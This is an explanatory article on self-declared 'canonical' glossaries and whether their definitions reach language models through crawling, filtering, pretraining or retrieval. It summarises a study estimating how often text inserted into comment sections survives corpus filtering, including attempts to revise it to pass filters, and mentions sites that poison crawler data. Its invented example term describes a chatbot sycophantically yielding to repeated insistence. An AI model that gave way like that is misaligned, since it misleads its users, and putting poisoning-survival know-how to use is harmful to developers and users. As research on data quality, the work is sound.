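# Unvetted terminology pages and the concepts language models learn

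## How web text reaches a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what words mean from text, much of which comes from the public web. The web also contains unvetted terminology pages, which are glossaries in which one author defines a set of terms and presents the definitions as authoritative, though nobody independent of the author has reviewed or adopted them. Some authors openly write these pages for language models to absorb. Such a page can affect a chatbot's answers in two different ways, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

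### Tokens and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed list. Most common English words are a single token, while rarer words break into several. Suppose a glossary defines the invented word "drellance" as a chatbot's growing tendency, as a conversation gets longer, to accept a claim it rejected at the start, even though the user has offered no new argument. A token list is very unlikely to contain "drellance" whole, so the model would receive fragments, perhaps "d", "rell" and "ance", and would have to learn from the surrounding text that these fragments in this order form a word.

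Pretraining is the first stage of training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text of T tokens, the program computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all positions, of ln p(next token, given the tokens before it)

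Suppose the next token in the glossary's sentence is "readiness". If the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it would have been about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. Anything the model learns about a word during pretraining comes from predicting sentences that contain it, and the loss doesn't measure whether those sentences are true.

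A typical web page is a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a recent model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Essential AI (2025), in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, published a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or roughly 1,000 tokens per document. One page of that average length would make up about one part in 20 billion of the JoyAI corpus. Pretraining also usually makes only one pass or a few passes over the data, as Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *GneissWeb*, so the model does not process the page often.

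A single glossary is a tiny share of the corpus by those figures, but its share is a poor guide to its effect on what a model learns about a rare word. If only one page on the web uses "drellance", that page is the model's only evidence about the word. Experiments are needed to show whether one page is enough for the model to learn it.

### From a web page to a training corpus

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. The best-known public source of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive is free. Essential AI describes the archive as an 18-year crawl of more than 250 billion pages and says most web-scale datasets rely on it.

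Leading companies use Common Crawl too. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the rule aims to make training data more transparent and help people exercise rights such as copyright. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and includes "predominantly text-based reference sites" among the crawled material. A glossary seems to fit that description, but both companies describe their crawled sources by category, so an outsider cannot look up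 whether a particular glossary went into either model.

No crawl covers the whole web. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. The archive described in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) was about as large and drew on 40.2 million hosts; about 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the crawler. Common Crawl (2026) wrote in January that its crawler gives priority to sites with high "harmonic centrality", a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. An isolated personal glossary has low harmonic centrality. The crawler may also rarely revisit it, since Common Crawl (2026) wrote in July that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change.

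A page that no crawler fetches and no one copies elsewhere has little chance of entering a pretraining corpus. Stephen Burns, who works at Common Crawl, makes a stronger claim in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026): "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That goes too far for companies that also run their own crawlers.

The crawler brings back HTML, the code behind a page, including its menus, advertisements and footers. An extraction program is meant to keep the main text and drop the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that the makers of some large public datasets used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, while others ran tools that remove more of the clutter. If a glossary's banner calls the site the canonical dictionary of its field, that claim may be removed with the page header, but the same claim inside an entry will probably stay.

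Filtering comes next and removes far more text than most people would guess. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the counts for an English corpus they built from twelve years of Common Crawl archives.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw documents, 2013 to 2024 | 184.9 |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 |
| After blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| After applying rules on form, such as a minimum length | 34.2 |
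| After scoring by a quality classifier | 23.2 |
| After removing near-copies | 8.0 |
| After removing pages with nearly the same content in different wording | 6.4 |

Only about 3.5 percent of the raw documents survived, and the team then sampled from those to reach a final corpus of 2 trillion tokens. Most of the removed documents were copies, many presumably from repeated crawls of the same page, so counting distinct documents gives a fairer idea of a page's chance of surviving. The blocklist, the rules and the quality classifier (a small model that scores pages, here mostly on form and not on whether their content was true) together removed about 44 percent of the 41.4 billion distinct documents.

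Because copies are removed, frequent crawling helps someone who wants to spread a definition less than it might seem. A hundred identical captures of one page are reduced to one, and posting the same glossary on fifty sites runs into the same problem. The developers of the Beam model removed exact and near-duplicate documents across their entire training mixture, accepting some wrongful deletions for the sake of speed and coverage (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Rewording each copy would get past many filters that compare strings of words, but it would be less reliable against the last step in the table, where Li and colleagues compared numerical representations of what the documents mean.

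### What post-training adds

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or may just as well write five more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, people or other models judge them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists such prompts and preference data as part of the training corpus. Anthropic's system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

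Post-training changes the same weights as pretraining, so it can strengthen, weaken or merely hide what a model learned from the web. A developer is unlikely to have written any examples about drellance, so post-training may leave whatever the model learned about that word from a glossary more or less unchanged. It is more likely to affect words such as "assistant" or "AI", because developers have their own views on how a model should describe itself. Post-training can also teach a model to respond that a word is unfamiliar instead of guessing its meaning, which affects how much an outsider can learn by asking.

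The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it, but other things also influence what users see. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and it sells them as separate products because Fable has safeguards that Mythos relaxes for approved customers. The text that a system gives the model matters at least as much, and it provides a second way for a web page to affect an answer.

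### Training and retrieval

Retrieval means searching the web when someone asks a question and copying passages from the results into the model's input. The model can then draw on those passages when it writes its answer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a page retrieved in one conversation has no effect on a new one unless the system retrieves it again.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate bots for training and search. OpenAI collects possible training material with GPTBot, builds its search results with OAI-SearchBot, and visits individual pages at a user's request with ChatGPT-User. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Site owners can set different rules for each bot in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may fetch, and so can keep a page out of future training while leaving it open to search. But if a site admits both GPTBot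 and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the owner can't tell from a visit in the server log how OpenAI used the page.

The two routes can look the same to a user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what drellance is and gets a paraphrase of the glossary's definition. The model's weights may encode the definition because the page was in its pretraining data, or they may encode nothing about the word and the system may have found the glossary through a search just before answering. A link beneath the answer suggests retrieval but does not prove that the model needed it, since a system may search for information that the weights already encode.

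To check whether a chatbot's definition came from its weights or from a fetched page, the user can turn off web search, open a new conversation and ask again without supplying any part of the definition. If the model still gives the glossary's meaning, the likely source is its weights. If it gives no definition, or a different one, the earlier answer most likely came from the fetched page. Many chatbots can also draw on notes from earlier conversations, so those have to be off as well. A transparent phrase such as "late-conversation agreement" would be a bad choice for the test, because a model could work out its meaning even if the phrase never appeared in its training data.

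The date a term was coined can also help show how its definition reached a model. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, which is when the model's knowledge of the world ends. If someone coined "drellance" in August 2026 and Fable 5.1 defines it correctly, the definition almost certainly reached the model through its input.

The routes also differ in how long their effects last. After a site owner changes the rules in robots.txt, OpenAI needs about 24 hours to adjust its search results. Blocking a training crawler takes much longer to have an effect, and may have none on pages already collected. Anthropic says that restricting ClaudeBot signals that the site's future material should be excluded from training datasets. A model that has already trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. Training can also affect a wider range of answers. A retrieved glossary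 can matter only when a search turns it up, which mostly happens when somebody asks about its subject, while a definition learned in training could in principle affect answers to questions that nobody would think to look up.

A glossary's author can get a term into a chatbot's answers more easily through retrieval than through training. Retrieval can work soon after the page is published, and it does not require the page to influence a model trained on trillions of tokens. A chatbot that repeats an invented term may therefore have looked it up, so it is risky to conclude that the model has learned the term before asking again with search turned off.

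### Terms and concepts

A correct answer from a model's weights doesn't show that the model has the concept behind a term. Having a concept here means being able to sort cases and draw inferences, beyond knowing the word or phrase. For example, it is drellance when a chatbot corrects a user's wrong date and then accepts it after thirty messages of plain insistence. It is not drellance when the chatbot accepts the wrong date in its first reply, or when it changes its answer late in the conversation because the user has produced a document that supports the date. Someone who has the concept can tell these cases apart and can also infer that starting a new conversation might help with drellance.

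A model might recite the glossary's definition word for word and still count the second conversation as drellance, in which case it would have learned the term but not much of the concept. It is at least as likely that a model that has never seen the word could sort all three conversations correctly from a plain description of the behaviour. Such a model already knows a good deal about persuasion, evidence and chatbots that flatter their users, so the glossary would add little more than a label.

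A glossary can also give an old word a new meaning. If a page redefines "honesty" and a model learns the new definition, its answers will use the same word to cover different cases. Readers would see no unfamiliar word to alert them to the change, and testing only whether the model knows the term would not reveal it.

Do unvetted terminology pages change the terms and concepts in language models' weights, including those the models use for AI and for themselves? If so, how much text does it take, and does the change affect a model's outputs and actions when its context contains no glossary?

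## What an unvetted terminology page is

An unvetted terminology page claims authority but has been neither reviewed nor adopted independently. If the drellance glossary opened with "here are some words I find useful", it would not qualify, however odd the words were, because its author would be claiming no authority. If it opened with "canonical definitions, version 1.0", it would qualify until a committee examined and approved the entry, or researchers with no tie to the author began to use "drellance" in their own experiments.

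Some authors claim authority by calling a definition canonical, official or normative, and some by telling readers which text should prevail when two conflict. "I coined this word in 2019" is a historical claim. It may well be true, but it doesn't by itself establish how anyone else should use the word. Review means that someone other than the author had the chance to change or reject a definition. Adoption means that other people use the term in the defined sense for their own purposes, so an author doesn't show adoption by quoting one of his websites on another.

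An unvetted definition can still be clear and useful, and committee approval doesn't guarantee a good one. Showing that nobody has adopted a term is hard because it requires searching every source other than the page itself, so any classification of a real page, including the ones below, is provisional.

### Pages that look similar

Standards are the clearest case of vetted terminology. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) after committees of national experts drafted it and national standards bodies voted on it. ISO forbids posting the standard online without written permission, whereas people who write unvetted pages usually want them copied as widely as possible.

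Trade glossaries are harder to classify. *Key terms for AI governance* (2023) is published by IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. It has grown to 99 entries, and IAPP credits "valuable feedback from top experts". Feedback is a weaker check than a vote because IAPP can ignore it, but people other than the author have at least read the definitions.

A company glossary can lack outside review and still fall outside the category. For example, Kalman | Systems+ publishes a *Glossary • Bibliography • Controlled Vocabulary* with 348 items, partly derived from a law dictionary and global standards. The company says the glossary discloses its own "mental model, biases, and general vocabulary" and is not enforceable against statute or case law, which comes close to disclaiming authority. Many marketing glossaries just explain an industry's existing vocabulary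 to attract visitors from search engines, while others present the company's own terms as definitive to sell a service.

Researchers and engineers also coin terms all the time. Simon Willison, a software developer, introduced "prompt injection" on his blog in September 2022 to name attacks that slip instructions into the text an AI system processes. No committee had reviewed the term, but it named a problem that other people could reproduce. Security researchers adopted it, and the US standards agency NIST now uses it in its taxonomy of attacks. A good term can therefore start on a personal web page. Someone who publishes an unvetted terminology page, however, claims from the first day that its terms have the standing "prompt injection" gained only through later use by others.

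### Reporting, stipulating and refining

The philosopher Richard Robinson, in *Definition* (1950), separated lexical definitions, which report how people use a word, from stipulative definitions, which announce how the author will use it. A dictionary that defined "kettle" as a kind of shoe would be false, because English speakers don't use the word that way. A stipulative definition can't be false in this way, so if someone writes "by 'drellance' I shall mean the following", a reader can complain that the word is ugly or useless, but not that it really means something else.

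In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described another activity, explication, in which someone proposes a more exact concept to replace a vague one already in use, for some purpose. In his example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one because they could state many more general truths about the animals it covered. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements permit. He thought an explication could be better or worse, but not true or false, and that people would find out how good it was by working with it.

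Unvetted terminology pages often don't make clear whether they are reporting a word's established meaning or assigning a new one. "Drellance is a chatbot's growing tendency to accept a claim it rejected at the start" reads like a dictionary entry, although its author made the word up. A human reader who realises this can give the sentence less weight. Whether a language model does the same is an empirical question, and the model has less information to use when the sentence doesn't show that the word is invented.

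A definition can also include a factual claim without giving any evidence for it. Anyone can define "drellance" as a tendency that grows with the length of a conversation, but the definition doesn't show that chatbots have such a tendency.

### Who has authority over a word

Some people have authority over words. Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he meant by it what people who can tell the trees apart mean. Similarly, most people who wear gold can't test for it and rely on those who can. Putnam called this arrangement a division of linguistic labour.

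On this account, a person's authority over a word depends on their ability to sort cases reliably and on other speakers' willingness to defer to them. An author can't produce either by declaring it, so writing "canonical" at the top of an entry doesn't give the author a better test for drellance or change what anyone else will do in a disputed case.

Some declarations do change how people use a term, because the body making them already has authority. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto, and textbooks changed. Astronomers already looked to the union on questions of naming. A parliament can define "AI system" for the purposes of an act, and courts will apply the definition because they already have a duty to apply statutes. Such authority has limits, and some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet.

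The inventor of a word has a better claim than most people to decide what it means, because at first nobody else uses it. That claim weakens as the word spreads. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a unit of cultural transmission, but most people now use it for funny pictures with captions.

Chatbots complicate Putnam's picture because people ask them what words mean and may accept the answer, much as they would accept a jeweller's opinion about a ring. If a model had learned its definition from a private glossary, those people would in effect be deferring to the glossary's author, whom nobody had judged able to tell which cases the word covers. This is probably the best reason to care about unvetted definitions. A self-declared authority's definition does no harm if everyone ignores it, but a model could repeat it without the label that would have made a reader suspicious.

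### Five specimens

Gautier Dorval runs a website about what he calls interpretive governance, roughly the control of how AI systems interpret what people and organisations publish. One of its entries, *Machine-first canon* (2026), has a version number and a "stabilization" date and is presented as "the canonical definition" of its term. A machine-first canon is a layer of a website written so that machines can identify the site's authoritative concepts, its exclusions and which of its sources take precedence. Dorval also wants search engines to have one clear page to associate with the term.

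In the entry, Dorval rules out hidden instructions, prompts and tricks for manipulating crawlers, and warns that a structured file doesn't prove that outside systems comply with it. He uses the term "artifact inflation" for the mistake of treating a file "as if its existence alone created authority". Although he labels his own definitions canonical, this is very close to Putnam's lesson.

The Mycal Terms glossary has a theory of why someone would want to own the canonical page. Its entry *Primary Node of Inference*, a term it dates to March 2026, describes the representation of a concept that an AI system treats as its default source. Becoming that source is, in the entry's words, "the functional equivalent of owning the canonical definition". Another entry, *Canonical Drift*, describes how perceived authority moves from the person who had an idea to the page with the best structure and the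 most cross-links. According to both entries, that page need not be the earliest or the most accurate, and the drift is a side effect of how models represent concepts, not theft. They recommend structuring pages better instead of shouting louder.

These two entries define their terms using strong claims about the inside of language models, for instance that the geometry of a model's representations "collapses toward" one node. That may or may not happen, and showing it would take measurements on models rather than a definition.

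Tatsuya Shimomoto is the most explicit about writing for models. His *Authorship Strategy Knowledge Graph* is a machine-readable map of a theory about how authors should publish once AI systems carry their ideas to readers. He argues that authorship drew its value from scarcity in the age of print and now draws it from diffusion, which he describes as "maximal LLM absorption and channel breadth". Coined words are central to his plan because, he argues, ordinary vocabulary disappears when a model paraphrases a text, while an invented word survives and points back to its inventor. He calls these words "semantic signatures of authorship". He distinguishes two ways an idea can reach a model, slowly through training and quickly through retrieval, and proposes to test the first by asking models about a concept and its author with search switched off.

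Shimomoto also sets himself rules that many academics could use. He allows a new term only if the concept is new, one sentence of existing vocabulary can define it, and nobody else is using the name. Before claiming to be first, an author should search for earlier work that would refute the claim. Authors may improve how a text is distributed but should never change its content to suit the machines. He also reports setbacks. He had recommended llms.txt, a summary file for AI systems, but its apparent effect on citations turned out to be noise. The host of a community-run database of authors and works judged his account promotional and deleted all the entries he had created there. The host cited his overall pattern of editing and no individual edit, so the decision was more about self-promotion than about any definition. Shimomoto concluded that such records are a poor basis for an author's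 standing because others can revoke them.

Kalicube's entry for *Entity Canonical* is an example from marketing. The company credits Jason Barnard with coining the term in 2019 and defines it as the main web page that a person or brand controls, and "the definitive source of factual information" about them for people and algorithms. Setting up this page is the first step of the Kalicube Process, the company's proprietary method. The entry acknowledges that Barnard adapted an older idea, the "canonical URL", a tag that site owners use to tell search engines which of several duplicate pages to treat as the main one. It also recommends linking to outside sources that corroborate the page.

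The adaptation stretches the old idea quite far. A site owner is well placed to say which copy of a page is the main one, and a company is a fair authority on its own address and founding date. The company has much less authority on whether its products are any good, but a reader who sees the label "definitive source" could easily trust it on both.

Kyungae Ahn, of the University of the People, deposited a terminology document on Zenodo, a repository that accepts research files without peer review. The document gives "canonical definitions" for what Ahn counts as thirty-two original terms from a ten-paper series, *The Decalogy on Artificial Intelligence*, and lists which other terms the reader has to understand before each one. Ahn says the purpose is to establish intellectual priority. Ahn also gives the document precedence wherever it conflicts with the phrasing of "an individual paper",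 apparently meaning one of Ahn's own rather than someone else's. This is a sensible rule, and contracts contain similar clauses. Ahn also describes a companion volume in which every paper proposes experiments and states what results would count against it.

The example pages claim less than their vocabulary suggests. Dorval denies that publishing creates authority, and Ahn's precedence clause applies only to Ahn's own material. But these limits are in separate sentences from the definitions, so a model or a person may learn a definition without them.

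### New words and new meanings for old words

A coinage is a new word or phrase that comes with its own definition. A redefinition gives a new definition to a word that is already in use. The *Glossary* of another site on interpretive governance coins "DualWeb" and "Q-Layer" and redefines the ordinary words "claim", "provenance" and "unknown". All 42 of its entries carry the label "normative".

Some redefinitions move a word further from its ordinary meaning than others. The *Glossary* defines a claim as "a statement asserted as true", which nearly any English speaker would accept. It defines "unknown" as a required placeholder for cases where nobody can establish the truth, and adds the rule that invention must not replace it. A fire officer who reports that the cause of a fire is unknown is using the ordinary adjective, not filling in a required placeholder. The rule may be excellent for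 chatbots, but it is about how to answer, and the entry makes it part of the word's meaning.

The two kinds should behave differently in training. A coinage such as "drellance" appears in hardly any other text. An enormous number of sentences already use "unknown" in the ordinary way, so a few pages that redefine it would probably have little effect. If a model did learn the new definition, however, it could affect many more answers, since people use the old word constantly.

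Many entries fall between these cases because they build a new phrase from familiar words. A model that was never trained on the Mycal glossary could still define "canonical drift" as some kind of change in a canon. It would be much less likely to define the phrase as a shift of authority towards the page with the best structure, so only that part of the definition could be evidence of the glossary's influence.

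Unvetted terminology pages about AI may present both new and existing words as original. Ahn's list of original terms includes "Fairpoint Principle", which looks like a coinage, and "Personhood", which is centuries old. Some glossaries of this kind appear under the names of chatbot personas.

### What vetting involves

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, with 65 terms. A group of experts chose terms that mattered to a risk-based approach to AI, compared European and American definitions where they could find both, and then selected, combined or wrote a final version. The sources sometimes used the same term for different things. The European source defined "adversarial machine learning" as an input designed to make a model fail, while the American source defined it as the practice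 of designing algorithms that withstand attack. The experts combined the two definitions. They called the whole list preliminary, said they did not aim for full harmonisation, and left out terms that legislators were still defining.

Outsiders could then send in comments from 27 October to 24 November 2023. According to the Trade and Technology Council's second edition, they sent 34 contributions on 41 of the 65 terms. The experts rejected the proposals for 14 terms because those proposals did not meet the published criteria. They amended 24 terms and added 13. They cut a sentence about inputs from the definition of "adversarial machine learning" and redefined the term as a field of study. In the definition of "autonomy", they replaced a degree of "self-government" with a system's level of independence from human involvement.

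This process was a limited check. The experts who maintained the list also decided which criticisms to accept, and they took the lack of comments on the other 24 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, though commenters may just have lacked time to address them in four weeks. Still, people with no stake in the wording had a chance to object, the council published their comments, and some definitions changed as a result. A reader who dislikes the definition of "autonomy" can find out where it came from. None of the five specimens gives outsiders a comparable role.

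### Vetted sources disagree about "agent"

Vetted sources still define the word "agent" differently. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the research lab of the French data protection authority, compares definitions from several European bodies and finds none that everyone accepts. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources takes its definition from ISO. The lexicon of the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office gives three senses in a single entry: a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, the model in a reinforcement learning process, and a program that relies on a large language model for complex tasks that need planning and outside tools.

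Darous mentions robot vacuum cleaners, which use sensors to steer around obstacles, as an early kind of AI agent. To make the disagreement easier to see, the last column below applies each body's wording to a robot vacuum that contains no language model.

| Body | What counts as an AI agent | Is the vacuum an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government, from ISO | An automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals | Yes |
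| European Commission | An AI system that processes information from its environment and acts on that basis | Yes, if it is an AI system |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Software or a system that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy | Yes |
| Spanish data protection agency | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | No |
| US defence lexicon, language-model sense | A program that relies on a large language model for complex tasks with planning and tools | No |

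The meaning of "agentic AI" is no more settled. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the features that existing definitions mention most often, and Darous counts around ten definitions in it. A summary on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves the term mainly for systems in which several agents coordinate. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar distinction. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs makes no distinction and prefers "agentic AI" in every case.

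In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) survey eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and argue that most get the technology wrong. They write that a single system that pursues goals with tools is already agentic, so a definition should not require several agents. They also reject "levels" of autonomy, because they think a system becomes agentic when its structure changes from producing one output to running in a loop of acting and observing. They propose their own definition, assembled from the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI.

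Osmond and Jego's structural point is useful, but it doesn't show that the regulators were mistaken about the word. Engineers want a concept that describes how the software works, while regulators want one that helps to assign duties. In Carnap's terms, each group can offer an explication that is fruitful for its own purpose. Osmond and Jego's own definition still involves degrees, since it asks for "minimal human intervention", and a system can need more or less of that.

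Official sources also borrow from unofficial ones. The Chief Digital and AI Office cites a blog post from Amazon's cloud business for the language-model sense of "agent" and an Oracle page for "chatbot". A vendor's wording can thus gain official standing without a public consultation.

The web text that a model trains on contains no single correct concept of an agent, so it makes little sense to ask whether a private glossary has pulled the model away from it. A fairer test of whether the glossary has corrupted what the model learned is whether the model's use of "agent" has moved away from every sense that competent speakers recognise, or has come to favour one sense only because somebody published it insistently.

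### How many pages there are

Nobody appears to have counted unvetted terminology pages. The nearest figure comes from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that website owners use to label content for machines. Its *DefinedTerm* label marks a word or phrase that has a formal definition. In August 2026, the label appeared on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains in Google's index. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) explains that Google and the Schema.org community count whole domains and publish only ranges.

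The domain count could overestimate or underestimate the number of unvetted pages. It includes dictionaries, reviewed glossaries and product categories, and it misses every glossary whose author didn't use the label. It also counts each domain once, whether the domain defines one term or ten thousand. Andreas Ehstand describes a bundle of fifteen subject vocabularies with about 150 terms each, part of a programme that he says covers more than 449 subjects. At 150 terms per subject, that one programme would define over 67,000 terms. Access to the bundle is restricted, so a public crawler may never reach it.

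Someone could estimate how many such pages exist by drawing a random sample of pages from Common Crawl, having a model pick out the glossaries, and asking people to judge which of them claim authority and whether anyone else uses the terms. Until someone does this, the belief that such pages are numerous rests on examples, which are easy to find by looking for them.

### The worry as an argument

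The worry about training can be put as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Unvetted terminology pages are numerous.
2. Many of them enter pretraining corpora.
3. A few pages are enough for uptake, so that a model trained on a definition uses it as true without having the page in its input.
4. A claim of authority makes uptake more likely, or at least does not make it less likely.
5. Terms that a model learns in this way change what it says or does.

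Therefore, unvetted terminology pages change what models say or do, although nobody independent has checked the definitions.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. The number of pages matters for the overall scale of the effect, but a single page might be enough on a subject that almost nobody else has written about. The rest of the argument would hold even if a page's claim to authority, such as the word "canonical", made no difference. Such claims would weaken the argument only if they led models, or the filters that select their training text, to discount the page.

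The premise about what models say or do has a trivial reading and a worrying one. On the trivial reading, a model that has learned "drellance" can define it when asked, which follows almost directly from uptake. On the worrying reading, the learned term affects how a model classifies cases, gives advice or describes itself in conversations where nobody has mentioned the glossary. Only the worrying reading would justify much effort by developers.

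To show that a few web pages can change a model's behaviour, the evidence has to show uptake and a change in behaviour for the same kind of term, and after a similar amount of text. Uptake from a few pages is most plausible for coinages, which have no established meaning to compete with, while a change in behaviour is most worrying for redefinitions of words models use all the time, such as "honesty" or "agent". If one study showed that models easily learn made-up words and another showed that a model's concept of honesty affects its conduct, it wouldn't follow that a few web pages can alter that conduct.

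## Whether definition pages survive crawling and filtering

Nobody seems to have tracked whether a set of glossaries on the web ends up in a training corpus. The closest evidence comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), who estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how often comments that strangers post under an article would end up in training data. The paper is about propaganda, but a definition of drellance has to get through the same kind of extraction and filtering as a comment.

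### From a comment section to a corpus

The method, which Graf and colleagues call HalfLife, splits the chance that a text enters a corpus into three factors and multiplies them:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, if placed) × P(not filtered out, if captured)

To estimate the chance of placing a text, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced existing comments in stored copies, so they never posted anything on a live site. The replacements were short questions and answers averaging about 37 words. When the team ran an extraction program on each page, the inserted text survived in 71.9 percent of cases.

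For filtering, they used the tools behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A blocklist and a set of rules on such things as length, symbols and repetition let 28.8 percent of the pages through. A filter for English text passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained. Together that makes 5.5 percent. The overall estimate is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

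About 0.13 percent of crawled pages, or one in 750, could carry a stranger's comment into the corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool, so by that count comment sections give outsiders more places to add text, though no real commenter could reach all of them.

Whether a page survives filtering depends mostly on the rest of the page rather than the comment, because the filters score the page as a whole and a comment of a few dozen words is a small part of most pages. With the original comments in place, 7.2 percent of the pages survived, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5 percent. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed, but survival did not rise significantly.

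Text that a visitor can see may never reach the filters. The team also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens. A glossary that loads its entries this way would also be missing from the archive.

### A page its author owns

The author of a glossary doesn't need a comment section, so the chance of placing the text is 1. If the other rates stay the same, the calculation becomes:

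0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.040

About 4 in 100 crawled pages would enter the corpus, or 8 pages of a 200-page glossary. This assumes that a crawler fetches the pages, which may be unlikely for an isolated personal site. The rates also come from pages with comment sections, most of them running WordPress, so glossary pages may survive at a higher or lower rate.

The English filter removed so many pages because the crawl covers the web in all languages. A glossary in English would nearly always pass that filter, so the estimate should leave out this loss. It then becomes 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471, or about 10 in 100, which is 20 pages out of 200. The extraction rate is probably too low for glossaries as well, since extraction programs may discard comments as clutter, while definitions are a glossary's main text. If extraction always kept the definitions, the estimate would be nearly 14 in 100.

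These are all averages over many sites, but pages on one site tend to resemble each other. If a glossary's layout breaks a filtering rule, all 200 pages will probably fail; otherwise, far more than 8 or 20 may pass. An author who puts all 200 definitions on a single page gets either all of them into the corpus or none.

The developers' counts in *Olmo 3* (2025) suggest that the comment pages were not very unusual. The rules and the language filter kept 38.8 billion of the 252.6 billion web documents in the starting collection, or about 15 percent, compared with about 12 percent of the sampled comment pages. Removing duplicates then reduced the Olmo 3 collection to 9.7 billion documents, and 3.15 billion contributed to the final mixture.

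Other developers filter much less strictly. The CuraWeb filters described earlier kept about 56 percent of distinct documents. The estimate of 4 in 100 therefore applies to one pipeline, and the same glossary could be several times as likely to survive another.

Some opponents of AI publish a different kind of page for crawlers, filling their own sites with generated nonsense or subtly wrong text to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight such sites and found that Common Crawl had captured 564 distinct documents of this material from three of them in the first half of 2026. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only a rate-limit notice, and one displayed its text only after a browser had run its code. The team also searched for 36 captured pages in FineWeb, a large open corpus, and found one.

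The similarity between 1 in 36 and 4 in 100 is probably a coincidence. The sample is so small that the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 10 percent, and nonsense ought to survive less often than readable definitions. Still, the count confirms that a page can get from its maker's own site into a published corpus without anyone else endorsing it.

Many unvetted terminology pages could plausibly enter pretraining corpora even if filters remove most of them. If 4 in 100 survive, ten thousand crawled pages would contribute 400. But filters as strict as Olmo 3's would probably remove any given page.

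### Rules that a glossary could break

Some rules that filter web pages by their form could remove a glossary by accident. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes three filtering rules chosen by comparing good and bad web text. The rules drop a page if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, or if repeated lines make up at least 10 percent of its characters. Together they removed about 22 percent of the tokens.

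Suppose each entry in the drellance glossary has four lines: the word, "Status: normative", "Version 1.0", and a long definition. Three-quarters of the lines would be short, so FineWeb's rules would drop the page. Without the status and version lines, only half would be short, and the page would pass this test. The labels meant to convey authority would therefore cause the rejection, even though the rule is based only on line length.

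Some developers have found that common filtering rules remove too much. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a standard set would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the developers' curated web text on science, code and mathematics. The developers therefore sort websites by subject first and filter the technical ones separately. A glossary of AI terms might be more likely to pass if its site were classed as technical.

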